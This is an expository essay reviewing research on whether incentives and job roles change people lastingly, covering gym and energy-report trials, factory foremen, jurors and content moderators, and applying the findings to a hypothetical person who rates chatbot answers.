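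The largest test is a *megastudy*, an experiment that compares many programs at once on people from the same population. Thirty scientists, working in small teams, designed 53 four-week programs to get members of a gym chain to exercise more, according to Clearer Thinking. The basic program helped members plan when to exercise, sent them text reminders and paid them a small amount per visit. The other 52 added something to it. Each group had at least 455 people, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *A penny for your squats*. The best program gave people about 9 cents' worth of reward points for coming back after they missed a planned workout, and raised attendance by about 16% over the basic program.

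Katherine Milkman, Angela Duckworth and their colleagues reported in 2021 that only 8% of the programs in their megastudy had a measurable effect after the four weeks were over, even though the experiment was very large. That is about four of the 53 programs, and with so many tests, chance alone would make about one useless program look effective. The programs were cheap and mostly had modest effects even while they were running, so there was often little effect that could last.

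Together, the trials suggest that the first two were unusually successful. A few months after a month of paid exercise, most people exercise about as much as they did before it.

### Whether the gymgoers had a habit

Economists and psychologists use "habit" differently. In the economic model that Charness and Gneezy draw on, an activity is habit-forming if doing it now makes a person want to do it more later. By the definitions used for Ana, that would count as a new preference. The gym trials can't show a habit in the psychologists' stricter sense, because exercise still served people's goals after the payment stopped.

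Acland and Levy suggest that people may instead have learned that the gym was more pleasant than they had thought, or made friends there. They point out that knowledge and friendships should survive a four-week vacation. A link between a cue and an action seems more fragile, so the decline over the winter is some evidence of habit. But a new semester also brings a new timetable, and someone whose free hour has moved from noon to 8 a.m. may stop going for practical reasons.

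Buyalskaya and colleagues looked for more direct evidence of habit. People whose attendance was more predictable responded less to a program that rewarded extra visits, as one would expect if habit had made them less sensitive to rewards. But many of them may already have been going as often as they wanted to. *Context-sensitivity of behavior in field data* (Buyalskaya, Ho and colleagues, 2023), the supplement to the main article, reports that tests using other changes in the value of a visit gave no evidence of this insensitivity.

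Laboratory researchers have also had trouble producing habits in people through repetition. In outcome devaluation tests, rats given extended training often keep responding for a reward that has lost its value. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and her colleagues reported five failed attempts to get the same result in people, using versions of four published tasks. Participants given much more training were no more likely than others to keep responding for a worthless outcome. Two of the attempts tried to replicate the only published experiment in which extra training had seemed to produce this effect.

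One reply is that people had formed the habits but suppressed them. In a study Robert Hardwick and his colleagues reported in 2019, volunteers spent four days practicing which key to press for each symbol, and then the researchers changed some of the pairings. Volunteers followed the new rule easily when they had time, but often pressed the old key when they had to answer within roughly 0.3 to 0.6 seconds. On this view, seeing the symbol prepares the old response, and a person who isn't in a hurry can replace it before acting.

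Another reply is that an hour or so in a laboratory is too short and too artificial. Buyalskaya and colleagues describe a field experiment in which people kept eating stale popcorn while watching a film, a setting in which many of them must have eaten popcorn for years. Researchers are also trying other kinds of laboratory training. For instance, Grundmann, Arndt and colleagues (2025) used sequences of movements in *Studying human habit formation through motor sequence learning*.

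Although the failures do not show that people lack habits, they make it harder to believe that a few rejected offers could give the bargaining players one, particularly as nothing suggests that those players had to answer in half a second. It is also risky to infer a habit from how fast or effortless a response has become. Buyalskaya and colleagues cite an experiment in which rats trained for 60 days pressed levers faster and more often than rats trained for 20, but were about equally insensitive to devaluation. Similarly, a rater who makes comparisons three times as fast as she did in her first week may still be choosing each answer for a reason.

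### What a habit formed at a rating screen could reach

Raters repeat their task far more often than people did in any of the gym trials. A rater who takes two minutes per comparison and works 20 hours a week makes 600 comparisons a week. The setting is also very stable, with the same page, two columns of text and buttons each time. In *Context Stability in Habit Building Increases Automaticity and Goal Attainment*, people whose setting was more stable reported higher automaticity. If handwashing is a fair guide, the simplest parts of the job could become automatic within a few weeks.

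A nurse at a sink does the same thing every time, but a rater picks the left answer in one comparison and the right answer in the next. Seeing the screen can therefore trigger an automatic procedure, such as checking the length of both answers before reading either. A verdict can become automatic only if something in the text triggers it. If Ana has marked down hundreds of replies that open with "What a great question!", those words may come to prompt a low score before she has read any further.

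Where a habit shows up depends on which of these cues it needs. A habit that needs the screen should appear when Ana starts another project on the same platform. If the new guideline asks for friendly replies, she may still mark them down for a while, especially if she works fast, and the company will collect ratings that reflect the old guideline. The habit should have little effect at her brother's kitchen table, where there are no columns or buttons. If she picks his plainer letter there, a new preference, belief, standard or skill is a more likely explanation than this habit.

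A habit triggered by wording alone could carry over to more situations outside work. It might affect which emails she finishes reading, or which reply she picks if a chatbot at home offers her two, but only when she sees a phrase much like the ones at work and responds quickly. It is less likely to affect her when she spends an evening helping with her brother's job application, because she has time to think about what the employer would like.

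Neither habit affects many of her choices, such as whether she praises a colleague, which job she takes and how honest she wants her friends to be with her. She never sees the old cue when making these choices, and she usually has time to reflect. The work could still influence them, but only by changing what she values or believes. A person who moves to a place that doesn't trigger a habit can lose it without noticing, but she keeps her values.

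The end of a rating job also removes the cue more completely than the end of a gym payment does. Gym members could still walk past the building, but a former contractor usually can't log in, so she has no occasion to act on the habit or unlearn it. Lally's volunteers recovered from a missed day, but long gaps seem to matter. For 76% of the gymgoers in Buyalskaya's data, the time since the last visit helped predict whether they would go again, and a longer gap made a visit less likely. A contractor who returns after a four-month break between projects may have lost much of her routine.

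When a company changes a guideline, it could test whether its raters have formed a habit. Suppose raters have spent three months choosing the shorter of two answers and must now choose the more complete one for a new project. The company would randomly assign half of them to the old screen and half to a redesigned one, and set a short time limit for some comparisons. New raters who had never worked under the old guideline would do the same tasks. If the experienced raters wrongly chose short answers more often than the new raters did, but only on the old screen and mainly when hurried, they would have a habit tied to the screen. If they made the same mistake on both screens, but only when hurried, something in the text would probably be triggering the habit. If they still favored short answers on the new screen with no time limit, despite understanding the new instructions, habit would be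 a poor explanation, and the researchers should ask whether the raters had come to think shorter answers were better.

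## Households sent reports on their energy use

Letters about electricity reduced households' use for years after the last one arrived, though they offered no payment. By comparison, paying people to visit the gym for a month usually had little effect once the payments stopped. Economists have since traced about half of the letters' long-run effect to the buildings rather than to the people who read them, so that half could last even if nobody had formed a habit.

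A company named Opower produces the letter, called a *home energy report*, for electricity utilities. The first page compares a household's recent energy use with that of 100 neighbors in similar houses. The second page gives feedback on the household's use and a few tips, such as buying a more efficient air conditioner. By 2014, 6.2 million American households were receiving the reports every month or every few months.

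### A few letters and two years of letters

Allcott and Rogers (2014), in *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions*, studied 234,000 households at three utilities. Households were randomly assigned to receive reports or not, and after about two years, randomly chosen recipients stopped receiving them. Because assignment was random, the difference in energy use between households whose reports had stopped and those that never received any shows how much of the effect lasted. The difference between households still receiving reports and those whose reports had stopped shows what further reports added.

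One utility had meters that recorded electricity use every day, so the researchers could see how people reacted to each report. After the first one, recipients cut their use by 0.3 to 0.4 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a day, or a little over 1%, which is like switching off six 60-watt bulbs for an hour each day. In the early months, people's efforts peaked about ten days after a report arrived and then declined. Households that received a report every three months lost about half of their initial saving within two months.

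Allcott and Rogers call this pattern "action and backsliding". In households that received quarterly reports, each of the first four reports immediately reduced energy use by about 0.2 kWh a day. If those savings had lasted, the households would have been saving almost 0.8 kWh a day by the time the fifth report was due, but they were saving only 0.35 kWh.

After the fourth report, the immediate reactions shrank to less than a fifth of their earlier size, and the researchers could no longer detect backsliding between reports. But the overall saving kept growing and reached 0.6 to 0.9 kWh a day in the second year.

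When the reports stopped after two years, the saving shrank by only 10% to 20% a year. The researchers followed these households for more than two years. If the saving kept shrinking by the same amount each year, it would take five to ten years to disappear. Between the early quarterly reports, it had shrunk four to eight times as fast. Someone who measured only the reaction to the first report would have expected the saving to disappear within months. A study of people who had rated AI answers for a week could be just as misleading about people who had rated them for two years.

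Households that still received reports saved 50% to 60% more energy than households whose reports had stopped, so about a third of the effect depended on continuing to receive them.

Something must have built up over the two years to slow the decay, perhaps habits, such as turning off lights, or equipment that uses less electricity. Allcott and Rogers checked utility records of rebates and loans for efficient appliances, insulation and similar improvements. At one utility, 48 of every 1,000 households that received reports had used these programs, compared with 44 of every 1,000 that received none. The difference accounted for less than 2% of the saving. But people can buy a box of efficient light bulbs without claiming a rebate, so Allcott and Rogers could not use the records to rule out smaller purchases.

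### What stayed when the residents moved out

In *Do The Effects of Nudges Persist?* (2026), Brandon, Ferraro and colleagues separated the effects of residents' habits from those of household equipment without observing either directly. They used 38 of Opower's experiments, which covered 1.8 million homes, and concentrated on about 140,000 homes whose residents had moved out after receiving at least four reports.

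While the original residents are still there, homes that receive reports use less electricity than control homes. This gap could come from what the residents do, from what they have installed, or from both:

gap before the move = people + building

When the residents leave, the reports stop, but the meter stays and continues to record the home's use. New people move into both sets of homes. None of them has received reports at that address, and the two sets of newcomers should be alike on average. Whatever the earlier residents had learned or become used to has left with them. If the homes that once received reports still use less electricity, the difference must come from something in the building:

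gap after the move = building

Subtracting the second gap from the first gives the part that left with the people.

Before the move, homes that received reports used 2.14% less electricity than control homes. After it, they still used 1.11% less. The building therefore accounts for about 52% of the effect (1.11 ÷ 2.14). The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 26% to 78%. *Do The Effects of Social Nudges Persist?* (Brandon, Ferraro and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the analysis, estimated the share at 35% to 55%.

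The comparison assumes that the reports didn't affect who moved out, and the two groups did move at almost the same rate. It also assumes that people left their equipment behind. If some took their efficient bulbs with them, the building's true share was larger than 52%.

The most doubtful assumption is that the reports did not affect who moved in. If efficient homes attracted buyers who already used little electricity, their low use would look like an effect of the building. Brandon and colleagues think this is unlikely because buyers seldom see a home's electricity bills and probably wouldn't choose a house for its light bulbs or weather stripping. The researchers could not check how much electricity the newcomers had used before, because the data identified homes, not the people living in them.

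Tenants often can't alter a building and may leave before an improvement pays for itself, so little of the saving should remain in rented homes after they move. The researchers found no detectable saving in rentals after the move, although the evidence that rentals differed from other homes was borderline (p = 0.07). Sealing drafts saves much more electricity in a home with electric heating than in one with gas. The reports had a larger effect in electrically heated homes, and most of the extra saving remained after the residents left. This pattern would be hard to explain if the remaining gap came only from thrifty newcomers.

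Researchers who had earlier studied similar letters about water use found no significant saving after residents moved, and concluded that habits explained the lasting effect. Brandon and colleagues reply that the earlier study had too few movers to detect a saving.

They attribute the other 48% of the electricity saving to habits, but this share covers more than habits. It includes anything that went with the residents when they moved out, such as skills, beliefs and a new standard for how warm a room should be. It also includes people's reactions to the reports themselves, which were still arriving when the "before" measurement was taken.

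In Allcott and Rogers's study, about a third of the effect depended on continuing letters. If the same was true here, 52% of the effect was in the building and about 35% needed the letters, which leaves about 13% for lasting changes in people. This estimate is rough, because continuing letters may also have prompted further purchases, and the uncertainty about the building's share alone means that people's share could be anywhere from zero to more than a third. Habits may have contributed, but these experiments give little reason to think they account for half of the effect.

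### Four ways for a change to last

A change can last for a different reason than the one that started it. Someone may buy efficient bulbs out of shame at a neighbor's lower bill, and the bulbs keep saving electricity after the shame has gone. *Persistence* (Frey and Rogers, 2014) uses the home energy reports to illustrate four pathways by which an effect can outlast its cause. The household examples below come from *How to Create Lasting Change*, Social Science Space's summary of the article. The rating examples apply the same pathways to Ana.

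| Pathway | In a household | After a rating job |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Someone turns off the light whenever she leaves the living room, without thinking about it | Ana scans every chatbot reply for an opening compliment before she reads the rest |
| Changed thinking | She comes to see herself as an energy-efficient person | Ana concludes that people who flatter are hiding something |
| Changed future costs | She buys an efficient appliance, which saves electricity each time she uses it | Ana saves an instruction in her own chatbot telling it not to flatter her |
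| Outside reinforcement | Friends and family praise her for saving energy | Friends start asking Ana for blunt comments on their writing, and thank her for them |

*Changing Behavior Beyond the Here and Now*, a companion paper by Rogers and Frey (2014), divides outside reinforcement into two kinds. The first is a cycle between people, like the one between Ana and her friends. The paper compares the second to a rip current, which carries swimmers out to sea once they step into it. For example, if the rating job helps Ana get hired by a magazine that wants plain prose, the magazine's editors will correct her whenever she gushes, although they have nothing to do with the AI company.

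A change in how people think can last without any practice. Rogers and Frey describe an experiment with college students who wrongly thought their classmates approved of heavy drinking more than they themselves did. Students who learned the truth were still drinking less than a control group four to six months later. In another study, boys in the Dominican Republic who were told how much education raises earnings stayed in school 0.2 to 0.35 years longer than boys who were not told. A rater who learns something surprising about flattery in her first week could therefore be influenced by it for longer than by a routine she practiced for months.

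Ana's saved instruction plays the same role as a light bulb in a household. Her chatbot is still blunt a year after the job, and a researcher who examined only its replies might conclude that her preferences had lastingly changed. But her brother would also get blunt replies if he borrowed her account, and he has never rated anything. To test whether Ana herself had changed, the researcher could give her a new account and let her choose between flattering and plain replies. If she chose the flattering ones as often as people who had never done the job, the change would have been in the account.

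Someone who deliberately keeps such an instruction may still have changed. She could have saved it because she had come to dislike flattery, just as a person may buy efficient bulbs because she has come to care about waste. But the instruction would keep working even if her dislike faded.

### Phone use after a bonus

Another experiment tested both a temporary payment and a tool that stayed in place. For *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their phone use. For three weeks, a randomly chosen group could earn $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

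| Period | Reduction in daily use |
|---|---|
| Three weeks with the bonus | 56 minutes |
| Next three weeks | 19 minutes |
| Three weeks after that | 12 minutes |

About a third of the reduction remained during the first three weeks without payment, and about a fifth during the next three. Allcott and colleagues call this habit formation, in the economists' sense. They acknowledge in a 2026 policy brief, *Digital addiction*, that it can also reflect learning. Some people may have discovered that they did not miss Instagram, which would be a new belief about what they enjoy.

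Unlike the paid gymgoers at Berkeley, these participants accurately predicted how much the bonus would reduce their later phone use. So it may be worth asking raters how they expect the job to affect them, although the phone users were forecasting minutes of use, which are easier to notice than a change in taste.

The researchers independently chose another group at random and gave them a tool for setting their own daily time limits for each app. People who reached a limit usually could not override it immediately. Setting limits was optional, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them into the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, access to the tool reduced use by an average of 22 minutes a day, and the effect weakened only slightly.

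The tool was still on people's phones, so this stable effect is not evidence that the people themselves had lastingly changed. Like the saved instruction, a limit restricts them each day without a fresh decision to stop. The researchers would have had to remove the tool to find out whether anything else had changed. The surveys had also guided people through setting limits that matched how much they said they wanted to use their phones, so simply offering the tool would probably have had a smaller effect.

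### Health after the payments end

Payments for healthier behavior have a longer record. *Personal financial incentives for changing habitual health-related behaviors* (Mantzari, Vogt and colleagues, 2015) is a systematic review of whether payments lead to sustained changes in smoking, eating, drinking and exercise, and whether this depends on the behavior, the size and certainty of the payment, or how deprived the recipients are. According to *Promoting healthy behaviour with financial incentives* (2026), meta-analyses show that the effects typically decline three months after payments end, and only occasional studies find lasting effects.

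Increases in exercise also often fade after incentives end. *Boosting Physical Activity Among Individuals With Low Engagement Through Double-Point Incentives* (2025) examines a program that doubled its reward points for a week. Of the inactive members who became more active that week, half were inactive again within three weeks. The study had no randomized control group, so some members might have become more active without the extra points. The paper also cites a meta-analysis in which only 4 of 18 studies of exercise incentives found a benefit after the program had ended.

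Smoking is the main exception, and researchers have changed their minds about it. Rogers and Frey quote a 2008 review of 17 studies that found "no compelling evidence" that incentives help people quit for good. A later review by Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence, covered 33 studies and about 21,600 people. *Vaping cessation interventions* (2026) reports that this review found high-certainty evidence that incentives raise quitting rates at long-term follow-up. But in a 2024 trial, 320 smokers on low incomes received counseling and medication, and paying some of them to abstain made no significant difference at 26 weeks.

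One possible reason for the difference is that staying off cigarettes gets easier once withdrawal has passed, so a payment that gets someone through the first months also helps with every later month. Exercise still takes an hour each time, however often a person has done it. In Frey and Rogers's terms, paying people to quit smoking may change their future costs, while paying them to exercise mostly covers present ones.

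### Which features predicted a lasting effect

In these trials, the best predictor of whether an effect lasted was whether people had set up something that kept working without further effort. Brandon and colleagues compared letters that told people how their neighbors or peers behaved. On average, 65% of the effect on energy and water use remained a year after the letters stopped. For letters about voting, giving to charity, saving money and obeying rules such as tax laws, only 4% remained. The researchers attribute the gap to the equipment available. A household can install a device that saves water every day, but a donor usually has to decide to give again.

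The fields also differ in that people use electricity every day but vote only occasionally, so they have fewer chances to practice voting. Brandon and colleagues also had to estimate some of the one-year figures from curves fitted to other measurements. The contrast between rented and electrically heated homes is better evidence for their explanation, because it comes from households that received the same kind of letter.

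How long the reports continued also mattered. The effect faded much more slowly after two years of reports than between the first few, and homes that had received three or fewer showed almost no saving after their residents moved. But duration alone is not enough, as Rogers and Frey show with an eight-month program that used lotteries to reward people for losing weight. Participants lost a significant amount, then regained all of it within four months of the program's end. The program may have left them with nothing that made it easier to keep the weight off, while two years of reports gave households many occasions to buy something energy-efficient.

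A short list of trials can make such patterns look more regular than they are. *How General is Educational Intervention Fadeout?* (2025) covers 87 randomized trials of educational programs with follow-ups. The effects of many such programs fade quickly, and researchers have struggled to find features that reliably predict which ones will last. The results for light bulbs may therefore be a poor guide to changes in knowledge or judgment, which have no obvious equivalent of equipment.

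If the pattern extends to rating work, most changes that happen on the job should fade afterward, because a contractor keeps very little from the work when she leaves. She may still have the settings on her own chatbot, a checklist she wrote, or a new job that rewards the same judgments. Researchers who follow up with former raters should record these things and then test what people choose without them, as in the test with Ana's new account.

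## Foremen, jurors and content moderators

A job can fill a person's days for years and give her new colleagues, new interests and a new boss, so if roles change people at all, jobs should change them most. But researchers usually study people who still hold the job, which makes it hard to tell whether they have changed or are only adapting to their position. A factory study from the 1950s avoided this problem because some of its participants later lost their new roles.

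### Two ways off the shop floor

Seymour Lieberman published the study in 1956 as *The Effects of Changes in Roles on the Attitudes of Role Occupants*. In the fall of 1951, more than 2,000 workers at an American manufacturer of home appliances answered a questionnaire about the company, its managers and the union. Over the following year, 23 of them became foremen and 35 became union stewards. Foremen supervise workers for management, while stewards represent workers in disputes with management.

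At the end of 1952, Lieberman gave the questionnaire again to both groups and to workers with similar backgrounds and earlier answers who had stayed in their old jobs. Compared with these workers, the new foremen had become more favorable to management and less inclined to give the union a bigger say. The new stewards had become more favorable to the union, but had changed less than the foremen. One likely reason is that foremen took on a full-time job and left the union, whereas stewards kept their ordinary jobs and usually served for only a year.

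The company may well have promoted workers who already liked management, but that alone cannot explain why their answers changed after the promotion. It is harder to rule out that their attitudes were already changing beforehand. The organizational psychologist Edgar Schein cited Lieberman's study as evidence that a new role changes attitudes, but he also thought that having the right attitudes helps people get promoted. A worker who was already coming around to management's view in 1951 might have impressed his boss and then kept changing, with or without the promotion. Lieberman could match workers on the answers they gave that fall, but not on how their attitudes had been changing.

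### Back at the old job

The company cut back during the recession of 1953–54. When Lieberman surveyed people a third time, at the end of 1954, 12 of the 23 were still foremen and 8 had gone back to ordinary jobs. Six of the stewards were still in the role, and 14 had returned to the rank and file because they had lost an election or not run again.

The men who were still foremen continued to favor management, on some questions even more strongly than before. The former foremen had mostly returned to their 1951 views. The former stewards showed a less consistent pattern, perhaps because they had changed less in the first place.

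A foreman's position gives him several reasons to side with management. He hears management's account of every dispute, he eats lunch with other foremen, and a stronger union would make his work harder. These reasons could change his answers even if his standards and preferences had not changed. He loses all of these reasons at once when he returns to his old job, so the new views he drops probably depended on the position, while any he keeps must depend on something he took with him. In the terms used for raters, becoming a foreman produced a clear in-role shift and little carry-over.

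The bargaining players, by contrast, were still rejecting low offers two or three days after they finished training an AI. The two results are compatible if memory alone can sustain a change for a few days, but a longer-lasting change needs support from a person's surroundings. The former foremen also met active resistance because they went back to work among people who distrusted management. Former raters seldom return to a group with strong views about flattering chatbots, so their opinions may fade more slowly than the foremen's did.

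Demotion is an unusual way to leave a role, however. A man whom management has just sent back to the assembly line has a new reason to dislike management, and on a questionnaire his bitterness would look like a return to his old views. The stewards provide a partial check, because management did not take their role away. They returned to their old views less consistently, which could be because bitterness explained part of the foremen's return. A simpler explanation is that the stewards' views may have changed less in the first place.

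The groups are too small for a firm conclusion. Each former foreman is 12.5% of his group. Suppose that all 12 continuing foremen call the company a good place to work and only 4 of the 8 former foremen do. If demotion made no difference, the probability that all four unhappy men would be former foremen is about 1.4%. If two of the continuing foremen were also unhappy, the probability that at least four of the six unhappy men would be former foremen would be about 14%, so two men's answers could decide whether the result was convincing. The study can support the overall direction of the change, which was similar across several questions. It can't show how much of the original shift remained, or whether the men's views changed back within a week or over a year.

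Rating may also change people less than supervising does. In *The Role of Action in Attitude Change* (1980), the social psychologist Herbert Kelman argues that significant changes in attitude always happen in the context of action, including action that a role requires. By action he means behavior that changes something in the world and has real consequences for the person, and he considers it stronger when it is public and hard to take back. He admits that nobody could test the claim in this form, because he could dismiss any exception as a trivial action or an insignificant change. But his criteria help in comparing roles. A foreman who disciplines a former workmate does so in front of others and has to live with the result, whereas a rater who prefers reply B clicks a button at home and nobody she knows finds out.

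Even very public action may not change an attitude permanently. Kelman's main example is Egyptian president Anwar Sadat's visit to Jerusalem in 1977, when crowds of Israelis came out to cheer him. The share of Israelis who believed that Egypt really wanted peace rose from about 40% to 90%. Kelman reports considerable backsliding as the negotiations ran into trouble.

### Jurors at the polls

Jury service lasts days rather than years, but it is useful for research because it is mandatory. Researchers who studied its effects on voting explain in The Jury Expert that it therefore brings in people who would rather have stayed at home. Court and voting records also cover people who would never have answered a survey.

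*Civic Awakening in the Jury Room* (Gastil, Deess and Weiser, 2002) found that jurors in one Washington State county who had reached a verdict in a criminal trial voted more in later elections than jurors who had not. For *Jury Service and Electoral Participation* (2008), Gastil, Deess and colleagues collected the records of 13,237 jurors in eight American counties and matched 65% of them to voting histories, which typically covered about five years before the trial and five years after it.

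Their comparison group consisted of jurors whose trials had ended early, for example because of a mistrial or a settlement. They had also received a summons, answered the lawyers' questions and sat in the jury box, but they never deliberated. Whether a trial ends early depends mostly on the lawyers, the judge and the parties, so the two groups should have been similar.

Deliberation seemed to matter only for criminal jurors who had previously voted in fewer than half of elections. The estimates for this group were as follows.

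| Experience in a criminal trial | Later turnout compared with jurors in canceled trials (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Reached a verdict | +4.3 | 3 |
| Failed to agree on at least one charge | +6.8 | 4 |
| Served only as an alternate | +2.2 | 4 |
| Saw the defendant plead guilty before deliberation | +1.9 | 4 |

Gastil and colleagues overstate this result when they call it strong evidence of an enduring effect. The estimate for jurors who reached a verdict was significant only at the 10% level, in a test that looked only for increases. The estimate for frequent voters in criminal trials was −0.7 points, also with a standard error of about 3, so the data do not clearly show that infrequent voters responded differently. Still, the result is more believable because the researchers had predicted it and because it is close to the 7.7 points they found in the first county.

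They also conclude that deliberating, not just attending a trial, raised turnout, based on a comparison with alternates, who hear the evidence but take no part in the decision. The estimated increase for alternates is about half that for jurors who reached a verdict, but the difference is smaller than either standard error. The amount of deliberation provides better evidence. Each additional charge a jury considered was associated with a further 1.3-point increase in turnout. The increase was largest among members of hung juries, which deliberated for nine hours on average, compared with less than four for juries that reached a verdict.

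Civil juries showed no significant effect on voting. According to HuffPost, Hans, Gastil and Feller (2014) later found that jurors who decided certain kinds of civil cases did vote more afterward. Dividing a null result into enough kinds of cases is likely to produce an increase in some of them by chance, so this finding needs to be tested on a new sample.

If the effect on criminal jurors is real, it reaches both of the higher levels of evidence. It transfers, because voting is a different activity from judging a defendant, and it lasts, because it appears in several years of records. Repetition can't explain how the effect started, because most of these jurors deliberated only once, for a few hours. A new belief or standard about what citizens owe seems a more likely cause. When the researchers interviewed 12 recent jurors, nine eventually compared jury service with voting, although the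 questions had led them in that direction. After a former juror has voted once or twice, voting may become a routine that no longer depends on the trial.

But turnout measures whether people vote, not whom they vote for. A juror could vote in every election for the rest of her life and keep the political preferences she started with. Similarly, a rater could become more willing to give feedback on restaurants or her colleagues' drafts without any change in her taste.

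### A weekend of discussion, a year later

In a *deliberative poll*, organizers invite a random sample of the public to discuss political issues, and survey their opinions and political participation before and after. In late 2019, "America in One Room" brought together more than 500 registered voters from across the United States for three days to discuss five major issues. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) compared these voters about a year later with a control group that had answered the same questions.

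By then, according to PolicyEd, participants' policy views and feelings about the other party had mostly returned to where they had started. But participants who began with little interest in or knowledge of politics were more engaged than similar people in the control group. They were more likely to know who controlled the House and the Senate, to think their own views worth listening to, and to vote. Stanford CDDRL's *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement* reports that the people most likely to show these effects had come to follow politics more closely.

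What people went home to may explain why their engagement lasted better than their new opinions. A Republican who had softened on immigration over the weekend returned to friends and news programs that gave her the usual arguments against it, much as the former foremen returned to the assembly line. Someone who had begun to follow the news found new reasons every day to keep following it. If the same thing happens to raters, a year after the job they may still notice how chatbots write but have gone back to their old opinion of it.

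People who give up three days to talk about politics may already be more inclined to become engaged than people who only answer a survey, which would weaken the comparison with the control group. Still, the lasting effects appeared among beginners, as they did among students who had rarely gone to the gym and, less certainly, among infrequent voters.

Discussion at work can change opinions about matters outside work. *Participatory practices at work change attitudes and behavior toward societal authority* reports a field experiment with 1,752 Chinese factory workers. Workers who had taken part in participatory meetings agreed less with statements demanding obedience and respect for authority, averaging 3.87 on a six-point scale, compared with 4.23 in the comparison condition (p < 0.001). The statements concerned authority in general rather than the factory's managers, so the difference is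 evidence that the meetings' effect carried over beyond work. Given Lieberman's results, a further test would be to follow workers who move to a factory without such meetings.

### Distress among moderators

Content moderators decide whether posts, pictures and videos break a platform's rules, so their work is much closer to rating than a foreman's or juror's. Some AI data workers do nearly the same job. *Time* reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya had labeled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could build a filter for ChatGPT.

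Most research on moderators concerns their mental health. *The psychological impacts of content moderation on content moderators*, a qualitative study by Ruth Spence and her colleagues, describes a heightened risk of burnout, compassion fatigue and vicarious trauma (trauma from witnessing other people's suffering). In an anonymous online survey of 167 people that Spence and colleagues published in 2024, 53% of those who identified themselves as moderators reported a clinical level of distress. When Spence and Jeffrey DeMarco surveyed 160 workers at a single international company, just over a quarter had moderate to severe distress, according to Middlesex University's *New MDX study reveals impact of moderating harmful online content* (2025). Working conditions may explain some of the gap, but so may recruitment, because distressed moderators have more reason to answer an open survey about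 distress.

These surveys collected answers from each person only once and had no comparison group. Suppose 200 people become moderators and the job leaves 60 of them seriously distressed. If 45 of those 60 quit and everyone else stays, a survey of the remaining 155 will find 15 distressed people, or about 10%, although the job harmed 30%. Now suppose that the job harms nobody but pays so badly that it attracts people in financial trouble, a quarter of whom were distressed before they applied. The survey will find that 25% are distressed, more than twice the rate it found for the harmful job.

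*Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* found that moderators who saw distressing content more frequently also reported more psychological distress. We would expect this if the content caused the distress. But whether content counts as "distressing" is partly the moderator's own judgment, and someone who is already anxious may find more of the same material distressing.

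It is just as hard to tell cause from effect in studies of remedies. *Content moderator coping strategies* found no association between wellbeing services and lower distress or trauma, whereas Middlesex University reports that a dedicated service made a real difference. Moderators who feel worst are the most likely to ask for counseling, so a useful service can look useless in a survey taken at one time. A service can also look more useful than it is if people who are already coping well find it easier to attend.

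Workers' accounts add detail that the surveys lack. The labor rights organization Equidem interviewed more than 100 data labelers and moderators in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines for *Scroll. Click. Suffer.* (2025). The workers described anxiety, depression and post-traumatic stress. Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan, a former Facebook moderator in Nairobi, wrote about mental illness and drug dependency among her fellow moderators for the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers investigate their own workplaces. Such testimony is good evidence that serious harm occurs, but it can't be used to estimate how common the harm is, because people with something to report are more likely to come forward.

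### Moderators who came to believe the posts

Some moderators report changed beliefs as well as distress. The best-known accounts come from the journalist Casey Newton, who interviewed a dozen current and former employees of a Facebook contractor in Phoenix for *The Trauma Floor* (2019). Some told him that they had gradually come to believe the conspiracy videos they reviewed. One had begun to doubt parts of the history of the Holocaust. Another no longer believed that terrorists had carried out the September 11 attacks. He had also mapped every escape route from his house and slept with a gun beside him.

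Sleeping with a gun was a new choice in his own life, assuming he had not done it before, and it has at least two possible explanations. Trauma can leave people constantly on guard, even if they know the danger is small. Or he may have concluded from hundreds of violent videos that an attack was likely, and acted on that new belief. Neither explanation requires a new preference, because he presumably wanted to stay alive before he took the job. Treatment for trauma should help in the first case and accurate crime statistics in the second, so his response to each would help show which explanation applies.

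One of several possible explanations for the new beliefs is the *illusory truth effect*, people's tendency to find a claim more believable once they have seen it before. Moderators see the same false claims again and again. Hause Lin and colleagues tested the effect on professional moderators in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (2024). The moderators rated headlines as more accurate if they had already seen them, but not if the researchers had got them to think about accuracy the first time. Moderation work could plausibly change beliefs in this way, though a small rise in a headline's rating is a much smaller change than coming to doubt the Holocaust. The study also suggests that instructions matter. A moderator who only has to decide whether a video breaks the rules may never consider whether it is true, while a rater who checks a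 chatbot's facts has to do so constantly.

Colleagues are another possible influence. Newton heard about an employee who walked around the office promoting the idea that the Earth is flat, and anyone he converted was persuaded more by him than by the videos. Some people must also have arrived with such beliefs. If one adult in 20 believes a given conspiracy theory, an office of 1,000 will open with about 50 believers, and a reporter can easily meet a few. Prior belief doesn't explain the people who told Newton they had changed their minds, unless they misremembered what they used to think. Their accounts make the effect worth testing, but a dozen interviews can't establish how often it happens.

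### Who takes the work and who stays

Benjamin Schneider (1982), in *Interactional Psychology and Organizational Behavior*, argues that researchers too readily assume that jobs shape people. People choose jobs that suit them, employers choose people who suit the job, and those who fit badly leave, mostly early on. The remaining staff grow more alike even if no individual changes. For example, long-serving employees tend to have more positive attitudes toward their work, but this would also happen if discontented employees had quit.

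In the same way, the share of people in a moderation office who believe conspiracy theories could rise without anyone changing their mind, because those who find conspiracy videos absorbing may stay longer than those who find them tedious.

Work can change people even when certain kinds of people choose it, and long-term studies that Schneider describes found both effects. In one, people with greater intellectual flexibility had more complex jobs ten years later, and complex work also seemed to increase flexibility. In another, rewarding work tended to strengthen the values that had led people to choose it. If raters are similar, the work may make fussy writers fussier. Schneider therefore distrusts experiments that assign people at random to situations they would never have chosen. Random assignment would show what rating does to an average person, which may differ from what it does to someone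 who applies for the job and stays for two years.

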